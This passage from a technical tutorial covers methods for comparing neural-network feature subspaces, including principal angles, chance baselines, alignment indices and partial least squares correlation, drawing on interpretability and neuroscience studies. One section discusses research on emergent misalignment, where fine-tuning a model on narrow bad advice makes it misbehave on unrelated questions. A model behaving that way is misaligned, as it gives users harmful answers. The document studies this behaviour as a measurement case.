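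One matrix calculation gives all the principal angles between two subspaces. Let the columns of *A* and *B* be orthonormal bases for the first and second subspaces, meaning that each basis consists of unit vectors at right angles to one another. Unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form *Ax* and *By*, where *x* and *y* also have length one, so the cosine of the angle between them is *x*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ*B*)*y*. The largest value of this cosine is the largest singular value of *A*ᵀ*B*, and the other singular values are the cosines of the other principal angles. The result is the same for any choice of orthonormal bases, but other bases give wrong angles, so an analyst who starts from classifier weights has to orthonormalise them first.

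The overlap score is the mean squared cosine of the *r* principal angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ)/*r*, where *r* = min(*m*, *n*).

The sum of squared cosines also equals the sum of the squared entries of *A*ᵀ*B*. The score is the average share of squared length that a vector in the smaller subspace keeps when projected onto the larger one. Because the sum is divided by the smaller dimension, a line inside a plane scores 1, even though the plane also contains directions outside the line.

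For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions contains the *x* and *y* axes, and a second contains the *x* axis and the direction (0, ½, √3/2), which is 60° from the *y* axis. With these vectors as bases, *A*ᵀ*B* has 1 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are therefore 0° and 60°, and the overlap score is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625. The angle of 0° corresponds to the line that the planes share. If the second plane tilts until it is perpendicular to the first, the other angle becomes 90° and the score falls to 0.5. The score can't fall further, because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line.

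A single summary number can hide important differences. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap score of 0.1. Another pair whose ten principal angles are all 71.6° also scores 0.1, but those subspaces share no direction. The smallest angle (0° for the first pair, 71.6° for the second) distinguishes the two cases, and the full list of angles gives more information.

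### The overlap expected by chance

The squared lengths of a unit vector's projections onto *d* perpendicular axes in *d*-dimensional space add up to 1. If the axes point in random directions, each squared length averages 1/*d*. A random *n*-dimensional subspace is spanned by *n* such axes, so it captures *n*/*d* of the vector's squared length on average. The other subspace has *m* basis vectors, so the expected sum of squared cosines is *mn*/*d*. Dividing by the smaller of *m* and *n* gives an expected overlap of max(*m*, *n*)/*d*, or *k*/*d* when both subspaces have dimension *k*.

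Two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/3, so the score of 0.625 in the example is slightly below chance. A large subspace overlaps substantially with almost any other subspace. In a layer of 1,000 units, a random 5-dimensional subspace and a random 500-dimensional one have an expected overlap of 0.5.

Most subspaces that analysts study in language models are small compared with the layer, so even random ones are nearly orthogonal. Two random 4-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 88.4°. Only about one random pair in a thousand has an overlap above 0.0019. An overlap of 0.3 would be informative because it is hundreds of times the chance level. A small overlap is weak evidence that the network has organised the two sets of features separately, since training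 that made the subspaces exactly orthogonal would only lower the overlap from 0.00078 to 0, a difference too small to notice.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, represented each of several image networks by the top left singular vector of its activation matrix, which is its dominant pattern of response across up to 50,000 images. Trained networks with different designs and training methods had patterns with cosines close to 1. Such close agreement between vectors with so many entries is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the "common subspace" was only one direction, and adding the second, third and later singular vectors gave no consistent result.

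### Comparison categories

Doing better than random subspaces is an easy test to pass, as a study of a language model's "personas" shows. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow range of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a structure in the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that might explain this. The model's layers output vectors of 5,120 numbers.

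Nadaf built a persona subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. In each domain, the model answered 12 prompts under a neutral instruction, then processed every answer twice, once after text describing the writer as reckless and once after text describing the writer as careful. The words of the answer were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the text before them. Twelve differences at each of 24 layers gave 288 vectors per domain, and Nadaf took their top four singular directions as the persona subspace. Nadaf repeated the procedure with contrasts of style, such as formal against casual, and of topic.

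| Contrast | Mean overlap between domains | Multiple of chance | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 45° |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 | 25° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 | 50° |

For persona, all six pairs of domains scored far above the chance level of 0.00078, ranging from 0.479 to 0.545. This shows that the persona subspaces of different domains are related, but not that persona is special in this respect, because style and topic also scored hundreds of times above chance.

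Nadaf therefore ran permutation tests, which pooled the persona subspaces with those of another category, shuffled the labels and recomputed the gap in overlap. Persona subspaces overlapped with each other more than topic subspaces did (*p* = 0.0017), but not more than style subspaces did (*p* = 0.9885). The small *p*-value is less precise than it looks, because eight subspaces can be split into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so an exact test can't give a *p*-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

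Even this comparison doesn't show whether persona is just a kind of style. As Nadaf points out, a formal register looks much the same in medicine as in code, so style would score highly whatever its relation to persona. The relevant quantity is the overlap between persona and style. Nadaf merged each category's four subspaces into an 8-dimensional core and found that the persona core overlapped by 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both below a limit of 0.30 set in advance.

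About 82 per cent of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core. The overlap of 0.182 is still more than 100 times the 0.0016 expected by chance for 8-dimensional subspaces, so the two are far from orthogonal. Only one or two of the eight cosines were sizeable, which suggests that the cores share one or two directions and are otherwise nearly separate. Nadaf concedes that the result concerns two particular sets of prompts, and that other style prompts might have captured more of the persona core.

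### Matching the rank

The angle expected by chance depends on the dimensions of the subspaces, so a fixed cut-off is unfair when the dimensions vary. In a layer of 4,096 units, the smallest angle between two random subspaces is about 85° if they are 9-dimensional and about 65° if they are 199-dimensional.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. They found a subspace for each of about a hundred concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or whether a carry occurs. The subspaces had a median dimension of 9 and a maximum of 199. For each pair of concepts, they generated 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as the concepts' subspaces. They counted a concept pair as overlapping if the smallest angle between its subspaces was more than 10° below the 5th percentile of the smallest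 angles for the random pairs, with a correction for the number of tests. Depending on the model and the task, 78 to 91 per cent of concept pairs counted as overlapping.

Much of this overlap follows from arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the product of the units digits, 21, fixes both the units digit of the answer and the carry, so a network that represents one of these will to some extent represent the others. The test also uses only the smallest angle, so two subspaces can pass if they nearly share one direction, even if the rest of their directions are orthogonal. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of each subspace is shared.

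Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, instead used a random baseline to argue that two subspaces are distinct. They trained one linear classifier to predict the correct answer from a model's activations and another to predict the answer the model would choose, then measured the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the two classifiers' weights. The mean angle rose from 60–80° in the middle layers to nearly 90° in the later ones, close to a random baseline of about 88.7°. The researchers conclude that the network encodes the two signals along distinct directions.

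Two subspaces can still be related when the angles between them reach the random baseline. Here, centred kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of scores arrange the same inputs, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, against at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. In a redundant layer, classifiers with orthogonal weights can still measure nearly the same quantity. Classifier weights are also noisy in thousands of dimensions, and this noise pushes the angles towards 90°. The angle between two classifiers trained for the same purpose on separate halves of the questions would show how much of the separation is due to noise.

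Across eight benchmarks, Park and colleagues found that the angle was larger where the model's answers more often differed from those of the correct-answer classifier. The rank correlation was 0.976 for a Llama model and 0.619 for a Qwen model, where it wasn't statistically significant. Part of this relation is expected, because when a model answers nearly every question correctly, both classifiers learn from almost the same labels and tend to have similar weights.

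### Matching the covariance

Random subspaces of the right dimension may still be a poor comparison, because activations don't spread evenly over a layer. Suppose they vary equally in *r* of the *d* dimensions and not at all in the others. Random *k*-dimensional subspaces chosen from within those *r* dimensions then have an expected overlap of *k*/*r* instead of *k*/*d*. With *k* = 4, *d* = 5,120 and *r* = 100, the expected overlap rises from 0.00078 to 0.04. A score of 0.513 would still be 13 times the chance level, down from 657 times.

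Neuroscientists faced this problem when they compared the activity of the same neurons in different situations. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 225 neurons in two monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Most neurons were active during both waiting and reaching, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same patterns of joint activity occurred in both periods.

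They ran PCA on each period separately and defined an alignment index. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, with eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and let the columns of *D* be the top ten principal components of the movement activity. Then

alignment = tr(*D*ᵀ*CD*)/(σ₁ + … + σ₁₀),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The numerator is the preparatory variance that lies in the movement subspace, and the denominator is the most that any ten-dimensional subspace could capture. The index runs from 0 to 1 like the overlap score, but it weights directions by variance. Suppose a set of activations has variance 9 along the *x* axis and 1 along the *y* axis. A plane containing the *x* and *z* axes has an alignment of 0.9 with it, and a plane containing the *y* and *z* axes has an alignment of 0.1. The overlap score is 0.5 in both cases. The index can also change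 when the two data sets swap roles.

Elsayed and colleagues built their baseline from 10,000 random samples of subspaces, drawn according to the covariance of the recorded activity so that directions the neurons used heavily were more likely to appear. The measured index was close to zero and significantly below this baseline in both monkeys. This is much better evidence of organised separation than a comparison with uniformly random subspaces could give, because the baseline is high enough for the measured index to fall clearly below it.

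Four existing models of motor cortex all produced more alignment between the subspaces than there was in the recordings. A later model, described in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021), reproduces the orthogonal subspaces. Not every brain region fully separates preparation from movement. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020) reports that in a region controlling eye movements, the main directions for preparation and for movement were neither orthogonal nor parallel.

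### Orthogonal subspaces with related contents

Orthogonal subspaces can carry the same information, as {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} do in the five-unit layer. Elsayed and colleagues found a similar relationship in real neurons. They fitted two exactly orthogonal subspaces, one for preparatory activity and one for movement activity, and used linear regression to predict the second activity from the first. The regression explained 95 per cent of the variance in one monkey and 97 per cent in the other, and it also predicted activity for reaches left out of the fit. They call this "orthogonal but linked".

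Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, applied the same methods to people. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. They mapped how each neuron's firing varied with the position of the player, of the prey the player eventually caught, of the prey that escaped and, in some sessions, of a predator. The alignment indices between these sets of maps ranged from 0.12 to 0.17, below the covariance-based baseline.

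They then searched for a four-dimensional subspace for each set of maps, requiring the subspaces to be exactly orthogonal, and fitted a linear transformation from one to another. Between the two kinds of prey, R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.92, and 0.85 on screen positions left out of the fit. The link between the player and the other agents was weaker, with an R² of 0.38 to 0.46, and 0.24 to 0.29 on held-out positions.

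These regressions show that exactly orthogonal subspaces can have closely related contents. They aren't evidence that the brain separates the agents, because the search imposed orthogonality. The size of the relation is harder to judge because the researchers divided the screen into 36 squares and smoothed the maps, so a held-out square resembles its neighbours. Their shuffled controls destroyed this smoothness, but two unrelated smooth maps of the same screen might also predict each other fairly well.

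Noise is a concern for the low alignment too. Chericoni and colleagues repeatedly split the trials in half and compared the correlations between neurons. In 48 per cent of the splits, the player's maps from one half resembled those from the other half more than they resembled the caught prey's maps. This is about what we would expect if the player and the caught prey had the same underlying structure and measurement noise made them look different. In every split, the player's maps resembled each other more than they resembled the escaped prey's maps, so the separation between the player and the escaped prey is more convincing.

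A test of a single readout also found a relation that the low alignment doesn't show. A classifier trained to tell left from right using the player's position was correct 73 per cent of the time for the caught prey but only 32 per cent for the escaped prey. Reversing its answers for the escaped prey would make it correct 68 per cent of the time, so the left-right direction was partly shared in both cases, but with the opposite sign for the escaped prey.

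### Rescaling the units changes the angles

Principal angles depend on how one measures length in activation space, and a network's behaviour may not determine this. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations *h* by a weight matrix *W*. Replacing *h* with *Dh* and *W* with *WD*⁻¹, where *D* is any invertible matrix, leaves the product *Wh* unchanged. But the dot product of two directions *u* and *v* changes from *u*ᵀ*v* to *u*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*Dv*. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart. Multiplying the second unit by 10 turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are 84° apart. Dividing it by 10 instead leaves them about 6° apart.

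Cain made changes of this kind in two trained image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between the activations for two images changed by an average of 0.13 in the handwritten digit classifier and 0.05 in the CIFAR-10 classifier.

Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix *D* doesn't change the number of principal angles equal to 0°, because it can't create or destroy a shared direction. Orthogonal sets of whole units also stay orthogonal if *D* only rescales each unit separately. All the other angles can change, and they change differently for representation vectors, along which a feature moves the activations, and probe vectors, which recover the feature. A representation vector *r* becomes *Dr*, while a probe vector *p* has to become (*D*⁻¹)ᵀ*p* to give the same scores as before. In the example, multiplying the second unit by 10 increases the angle between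 two representation vectors from 45° to 84° but decreases the angle between two probe vectors with the same entries from 45° to 6°. The dot product between a probe vector and a representation vector doesn't change, so an analyst can avoid the problem by measuring how much moving along one set's representation vectors changes the scores from the other set's probe vectors.

This freedom is more limited in some networks. Many transformers divide each activation vector by a measure of its size before using it, and an arbitrary *D* would change the result of that division and therefore the output. Raw angles may be more meaningful in these networks than in a layer that feeds straight into a linear map.

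Researchers often rescale the data before computing angles. Elsayed and colleagues divided each neuron's firing rate by its range plus a constant so that the most active neurons wouldn't dominate, and Chericoni and colleagues scaled every neuron's map to a variance of 1. Whitening goes further, multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. Cain recommends either making such a choice explicitly or using measures that don't depend on the coordinates.

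Whitening also changes what the angles measure. In the new coordinates, the probe vector that gives the same scores as *p* is Σ^(1/2)*p*, so the dot product of two probe vectors becomes *p*ᵀΣ*q*, the covariance of their scores. The cosines of the principal angles between two probe subspaces are then correlations between scores, called canonical correlations. Rescaling the units doesn't change these correlations, but they no longer describe the angles between the original directions.

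Whitening can amplify noise, just as standardising the units before PCA can. If there are fewer inputs than units, Σ has no inverse, so the analyst has to drop or dampen the low-variance directions before whitening.

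## Measuring shared covariance with partial least squares correlation

Partial least squares correlation (PLSC) finds patterns of response that two feature sets have in common. Given two tables of activations for the same inputs, it finds a weighted sum of the units in each table so that the two sums have the greatest possible covariance. It then finds a second pair, a third, and so on. PLSC doesn't whiten the data, so unlike canonical correlation it still works when a layer has more units than there are inputs. Neuroscientists use it to relate brain scans to behaviour, and much of the evidence about its reliability comes from their field.

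### Computing the latent pairs

Let *X* and *Y* be the activation matrices of two feature sets, whose rows are the same *n* inputs in the same order. *Partial Least Squares (PLS) methods for neuroimaging* (Krishnan, Williams and colleagues, 2010) describes the calculation for brain scans. For feature sets, it has five steps.

1. Subtract each column's mean. If the units' scales are arbitrary, also divide each column by its standard deviation.
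2. Form the cross-covariance matrix *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*/*n*. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the covariance between unit *i* of the first set and unit *j* of the second.
3. Take the singular value decomposition *C* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are weights for the first set, and the columns of *V* are weights for the second.
4. Calculate the scores *XU* and *YV*. The first column of each makes up the first latent pair, the second column of each makes up the second, and so on.
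5. Square each singular value and divide by the sum of all the squares. The result is that pair's share of the squared covariance.

The covariance between the two scores in a pair equals the pair's singular value. The first set's score in one pair is uncorrelated with the second set's score in any other pair, but two scores from the same set may be correlated.

In the five-unit layer, the sets {*a*, *e*} and {*c*, *d*} have only *s* in common. The rows of *C* are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its only non-zero singular value is √2. The first latent pair follows *s* in both sets and accounts for 100 per cent of the squared covariance. For {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, which have the same column space, *C* has two singular values of √2, and each latent pair accounts for 50 per cent.

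A share of 100 per cent therefore means that everything two sets share linearly lies along one pair, not that the sets are duplicates. To measure how much they share, one can divide the sum of the squared entries of *C* by √(*AB*), where *A* and *B* are the sums of the squared entries of each set's own covariance matrix. This ratio, the linear form of centred kernel alignment, is 0.5 for {*a*, *e*} with {*c*, *d*} and 1 for {*a*, *b*} with {*c*, *d*}.

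### Versions in common software

PLSC treats the two tables alike, so swapping them only swaps the weights. Partial least squares regression predicts one table from the other, so its result depends on which table is the predictor. Both methods are called "PLS", so a report that gives only the abbreviation doesn't show which one was used.

scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition*, part of the user guide to a widely used Python library, covers three versions. PLSSVD is PLSC as described above, with a single decomposition of *C*. PLSCanonical computes only the first pair, regresses each table on its own score, subtracts the fitted values, and starts again with what is left. This subtraction is called deflation. PLSRegression also deflates, but it uses the first table's score to deflate both tables.

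PLSSVD and PLSCanonical are equivalent for one component but can differ from the second component on. PLSCanonical uses deflation, which makes the scores within each table uncorrelated. PLSSVD doesn't guarantee this. But PLSCanonical computes each covariance from a different matrix, so dividing the squared covariances by a common total no longer gives shares of the original covariance.

All three classes also divide every column by its standard deviation unless the user sets `scale=False`. This default can reverse a result, as the next example shows.

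### Covariance and correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weights that maximize the correlation between scores, whereas partial least squares correlation (PLSC) maximizes their covariance. Covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so a latent pair can rank first in PLSC because its scores are strongly correlated or because they vary a lot.

Suppose one set has units *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the other has units *y*₁ and *y*₂. Only units with the same number are correlated.

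| | *x*₁ and *y*₁ | *x*₂ and *y*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each unit | 3 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Covariance | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of squared covariance, raw | 90% | 10% |
| Share of squared covariance, standardised | 10% | 90% |

On the raw data, PLSC puts *x*₁ and *y*₁ first with 90 per cent of the squared covariance, since their squared covariance is 2.7² = 7.29 and that of *x*₂ and *y*₂ is 0.9² = 0.81. CCA puts *x*₂ and *y*₂ first, with a correlation of 0.9. After standardisation, PLSC also puts *x*₂ and *y*₂ first, and the leading share is still 90 per cent. Scikit-learn standardises by default, so an analyst who wanted raw covariances but didn't change this setting would get the expected share but *x*₂ and *y*₂ instead of *x*₁ and *y*₁.

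Standardising makes PLSC agree with CCA here only because the units within each set are uncorrelated. In the five-unit layer, {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} share no unit but have the same column space, so both canonical correlations are 1. After standardisation, both PLSC singular values are 0.71. The CCA result does not change under any invertible linear mixing of the units within a set, while far fewer of these mixings leave the result of PLSC on standardised data unchanged.

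Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use the average of these standardised singular values to compare whole networks. They constructed pairs of models whose predictions became almost identical while their final representations stayed fixed and almost unrelated. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the dissimilarity based on PLSC stayed above 0.999 and the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. The mismatch was milder in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, because they arranged the classes in different orders. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. Similar outputs are therefore poor evidence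 of a shared subspace, whether it is measured by PLSC or canonical correlation.

Like any comparison of column spaces, CCA fails when there are too few inputs. With 1,000 images and two sets of 600 units whose centred activations are linearly independent, CCA gives at least 600 + 600 − 999 = 201 perfect correlations, even if the activations are random. PLSC does not guarantee perfect correlations in this case, but its singular values are also above zero for random data, so they need a baseline too.

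### Units that belong to both sets

Two feature sets chosen from the same layer may share units. Supervised pruning, which keeps the units that improve a network's fit to outside data, can easily keep the same unit for two different data sets.

If a unit is in both tables, CCA can put all the weight on that unit in each table and obtain a correlation of exactly 1. Ten linearly independent shared units therefore produce at least ten perfect canonical correlations. These correlations reflect only the overlap, which could be found by counting the shared units, and don't measure how the other units are related.

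PLSC has a milder form of the same problem. A shared unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is the largest covariance that two units with that standard deviation can have. Suppose two sets of 100 standardised units have ten units in common, and all the different units are uncorrelated. The matrix *C* then has ten entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere. PLSC finds ten latent pairs with perfectly correlated scores, and the shared units account for all of the squared covariance.

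The simplest remedy is to remove the shared units from both tables and run the analysis again. If the covariance largely disappears, the sets had little in common beyond those units. If it remains, the other units carry related information too. The full sets still overlap, so the report should give the number of shared units alongside the second result.

### Testing significance and stability

PLSC searches over many combinations of units, so it finds some covariance even between unrelated tables. A permutation test measures how much covariance arises this way. The analyst shuffles the rows of one table, which pairs each input's activations in that table with a different input's activations in the other, and recomputes the singular values. Krishnan and colleagues suggest 1,000 or 10,000 repetitions. The *p*-value is the proportion of singular values from the shuffled data that are at least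 as large as the original.

This test can't detect units shared by both sets, because shuffling breaks the correlation between a shared unit and its copy. The original covariance will exceed the shuffled values even if the sets have nothing else in common.

A bootstrap tests whether the weights are stable. The analyst draws a new sample of inputs with replacement, keeping each input's rows in the two tables together, and recomputes the weights. After many repetitions, the analyst divides each original weight by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of that weight across the samples. Krishnan and colleagues treat a weight as stable if this ratio is larger than 2.

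Resampling can change the order of the latent pairs or flip their signs. Many neuroscientists therefore use a Procrustes rotation to match each new set of weights to the original as closely as possible, often in the permutation test as well as the bootstrap. In *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*, Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the permutation test should include this rotation.

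The simulations used unrelated tables with 90 and 10 columns, with samples of 10 to 10,000 rows and 100 data sets at each size. With the rotation, the first latent pair was nearly always significant in the permutation test, although rotating only the smaller table's weights produced fewer false positives in small samples. Without the rotation, false positives were rare. The rotation causes false positives because the first pair in a shuffled data set already has the greatest possible covariance, so rotating it can only move covariance to later pairs. This lowers the significance threshold for the first pair in the original data and raises it for later pairs.

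The unrotated test has a different weakness in that it can find too many pairs significant. Danyluik and colleagues applied it to data from 28,804 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, relating the thickness of 64 brain regions to 17 lifestyle risk factors. All 17 possible pairs were significant. The rotated tests were stricter about later pairs, but every version found the first five significant. When the researchers ran PLSC on random halves of the sample and correlated the weights from the two halves, the correlations varied much more after the fourth pair.

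Analysts of neural networks usually have large samples, because they can run tens of thousands of images through a network. Two sets of units from the same layer rarely have exactly zero covariance, so with that many inputs a significant result is almost certain, even if the sets share little. The size of the relation on new inputs is more informative.

### Stable but wrong weights

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, measured the errors of both methods on synthetic data with a known true relation. With small samples, the correlation between the scores was too high when computed on the inputs used to choose the weights. Cross-validation, which tests the weights on other inputs, gave values that were too low by a similar amount. Both estimates converged on the true value as the sample grew, so a wide gap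 between them suggests that there are too few inputs.

The same pattern appeared in real brain data, which Helmer and colleagues reduced to 100 principal components per data set. With about 1,000 people, the estimates from CCA were far apart, but with 20,000 people from the UK Biobank they converged at a correlation of about 0.5. They also collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications and found that the number of samples per feature alone explained 83 per cent of the variation in the reported correlations.

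In small samples, PLSC's weights could also be similar from one sample to the next yet far from the true weights, because they were biased towards the first principal component of each table.

PLSC can rank an accidental covariance above a real shared signal when the unrelated directions have high variance. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their covariance in a sample of *n* inputs typically has a magnitude of about σ₁σ₂/√*n*. Suppose the dominant directions of the two tables are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10. With 100 inputs, their accidental covariance is typically about 10. A real shared signal with a standard deviation of 1 in each table and a correlation of 0.9 has a covariance of only 0.9, so PLSC will usually rank the accidental covariance first. Bringing the typical accidental covariance below 0.9 would take more than 12,000 inputs. The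 dominant directions hardly change between samples, so the weights look stable even when the covariance is accidental.

This makes split-half stability a less reliable check than the simulations of Danyluik and colleagues might suggest. Stability was low in their unrelated tables, as it should be, but those tables had equal variance in every direction, so the weights had no dominant component to align with. Real layers often do have a dominant component. A simple precaution is to calculate the cosine between the first pair's weights and each table's first principal component. If it is close to 1, stable weights are weak evidence of a shared pattern. Standardising the units doesn't remove the problem, since a group of correlated units still produces a dominant direction.

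Helmer and colleagues estimate that CCA needs about 50 inputs per unit, counting the units in both sets, to keep the errors in its estimated association strength, weights and scores below 10 per cent when the true correlation is 0.3. Two sets of 500 units would therefore need 50,000 images. PLSC needed even more inputs in their realistic example, and the number it needed grew faster than the number of units. Stronger correlations need fewer inputs. Reducing each set to its leading principal components also lowers the requirement, but may discard a shared signal that has little variance.

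### When PLSC can't detect a shared signal

Two theoretical studies from 2025 worked out how strong a shared signal must be for PLSC to detect it. In *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, Mergny and Zdeborová (2025) considered tables that contain a few correlated signals and independent noise of equal strength in every unit, with large numbers of inputs and units in a fixed ratio. Noise alone produces a continuous band of singular values with a sharp upper edge. PLSC can detect a shared signal only if the signal produces a singular value above this edge. Below this threshold, the leading weights contain essentially no information about the signal's direction.

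For one shared signal, let α and β be the number of inputs per unit in the two sets. The threshold τ is the positive solution of

τ³ − (α + β + αβ)τ − 2αβ = 0.

Let the signal have strengths λ₁ and λ₂ in the two tables, and let ρ be the correlation between its two versions. PLSC detects the signal when the larger solution *z* of

*z*² − (λ₁ + λ₂ + ρ²λ₁λ₂)*z* + (1 − ρ²)λ₁λ₂ = 0

is greater than τ.

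With as many inputs as units in each set, α and β are 1 and τ is 2. The strength λ is then the variance that the signal adds along its direction, as a multiple of the noise variance of one unit. If the signal is equally strong in both tables and perfectly correlated, PLSC can detect it at a strength of 0.73, while running PCA on each table separately requires a strength of 1. But if the correlation is 0.3, PLSC requires a strength of 1.32, so PCA can find a signal in each table that PLSC misses. The two methods require the same strength when the correlation is 0.58.

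Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, conclude that PLSC detects shared directions better than separate PCA does. By these figures, the advantage depends on the two versions of the signal being closely correlated. PLSC is most useful when a signal is strong in one set and weak in the other. With strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, *z* is 2.55, so PLSC detects the signal in both sets, although PCA on the second set alone would miss it.

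Mergny and Zdeborová also prove that, for a single shared signal, PLSC succeeds wherever CCA does. Their model assumes equal noise in every direction, so this result doesn't settle which method to use. In the worked example above, the stronger relation was between the low-variance units, and CCA ranked it first while PLSC on the raw data ranked it second. The best possible estimator in their model uses the covariances within each table as well as those between the tables, and detects signals that both PLSC and CCA miss.

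Léger and Chatelain add private signals, each of which exists in only one table. If a private signal's strength exceeds τ, it produces a large singular value even when the tables share nothing. The weights for its own table follow the private signal, and the weights for the other table follow no fixed direction. In one simulation, two tables with 8,000 rows, one with 800 columns and the other with 4,000, each had two strong private signals and no shared signal. Four singular values were clearly separate from the noise, at the values the theory predicted. This is a form of the accidental covariance described above that persists as the tables grow. A permutation test accounts for it because shuffling the rows leaves the private signals intact.

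The number of large singular values can also exceed the number of shared dimensions. A signal with imperfectly correlated versions in the two tables can produce two latent pairs instead of one. Léger and Chatelain simulated two shared signals, one perfectly correlated and one with a correlation of 0.2, and three singular values stood out. In a simulation by Mergny and Zdeborová, the first two latent pairs both came from one signal, and the second signal appeared only in the third and fourth pairs, so an analyst who stopped after two significant pairs would have missed it.

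The thresholds themselves don't carry over directly to neural networks, where the variation unrelated to a shared signal is rarely equal in all directions.

### Cross-validated spectra

Testing the latent pairs on new inputs removes much of this accidental covariance. In *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) calculate the weights *U* and *V* from one group of inputs, apply them to a held-out group, and measure the covariance of each pair of scores. Errors bias ordinary singular values upward because those values can't be negative, whereas held-out covariances can be negative and average zero for a pair with no real covariance. Listed by rank, the held-out covariances form a cross-validated spectrum.

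Gauthaman and colleagues divided the images into eight groups and held out each in turn. Single pairs far down the list were too noisy to measure, so the researchers averaged the covariances over ranges of ranks, using wider ranges further down the list. For a baseline, they shuffled the rows of one held-out table 5,000 times, without recalculating the weights.

They used this method on brain scans of people looking at photographs. With 766 images that every participant had seen, they detected covariance between different people's visual areas across more than 100 latent dimensions. The covariance declined steadily with rank, with no obvious point where it ended, so keeping only the first few latent pairs would have discarded many weak but reproducible ones. Within one person, neighbouring visual areas shared more covariance than distant ones at every range of ranks.

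The held-out covariance still depends on the units' scales. To correct for this, Gauthaman and colleagues divide the covariance at each rank by the geometric mean of the two tables' variances at that rank. In the example with *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁ and *y*₂, this gives 2.7/9 = 0.3 and 0.9/1 = 0.9, which are the correct correlations.

The correction can fail when the two sets order their patterns differently, as {10*s*, *t*} and {*s*, 10*t*} do. Both latent pairs have a covariance of 10, but each set's own variances are 100 and 1, so the ratios are 0.1 and 10. A ratio of 0.1 suggests that the sets are almost unrelated, and 10 is impossible for a correlation. Calculating the correlation between each pair's held-out scores avoids the problem and gives 1 for both pairs. Reporting this correlation with the held-out covariance shows both how closely the scores agree and how much they vary.

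### Modelling the exclusive parts

PLSC describes what two sets share, but whether they are distinct also depends on what each has alone. For {*a*, *e*} and {*c*, *d*}, PLSC finds *s* but does not show that the first set also follows *u* and the second *t*.

O2PLS, an extension of partial least squares, models these parts separately. It first identifies the shared subspace, then subtracts the shared components from each table and looks for structure in what remains. In the example, it would assign *s* to the shared part, *u* to the first set and *t* to the second.

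Errors in the first stage affect the second. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of O2PLS and optimization-based methods*, tested O2PLS on simulated recordings from two brain areas and found that it recovered the smaller subspace less accurately. When the shared subspace accounted for 25 per cent of the correlated activity, R² was about 0.70 for the shared signals and 0.90 for the exclusive ones. When it accounted for 75 per cent, R² was 0.94 for the shared signals and 0.64 for the exclusive ones. A slower method, which fits the shared and exclusive subspaces together, kept R² above 0.80 even when the two were unbalanced.

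An analyst comparing feature sets usually doesn't know the balance between shared and exclusive variation in advance. If two sets are nearly duplicates, O2PLS is least accurate about the small part that distinguishes them, which is where accuracy matters most. The number of shared components also affects the result, because O2PLS may count any shared pattern left in the tables after the first stage as exclusive.

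"Exclusive" also means only that a linear method detects no shared structure. If *s* varies symmetrically around zero, a unit equal to *s* and a unit equal to *s*² have zero covariance. PLSC, CCA and O2PLS would all treat them as unrelated, even though the first completely determines the second.

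## Comparing how inputs are grouped and spaced

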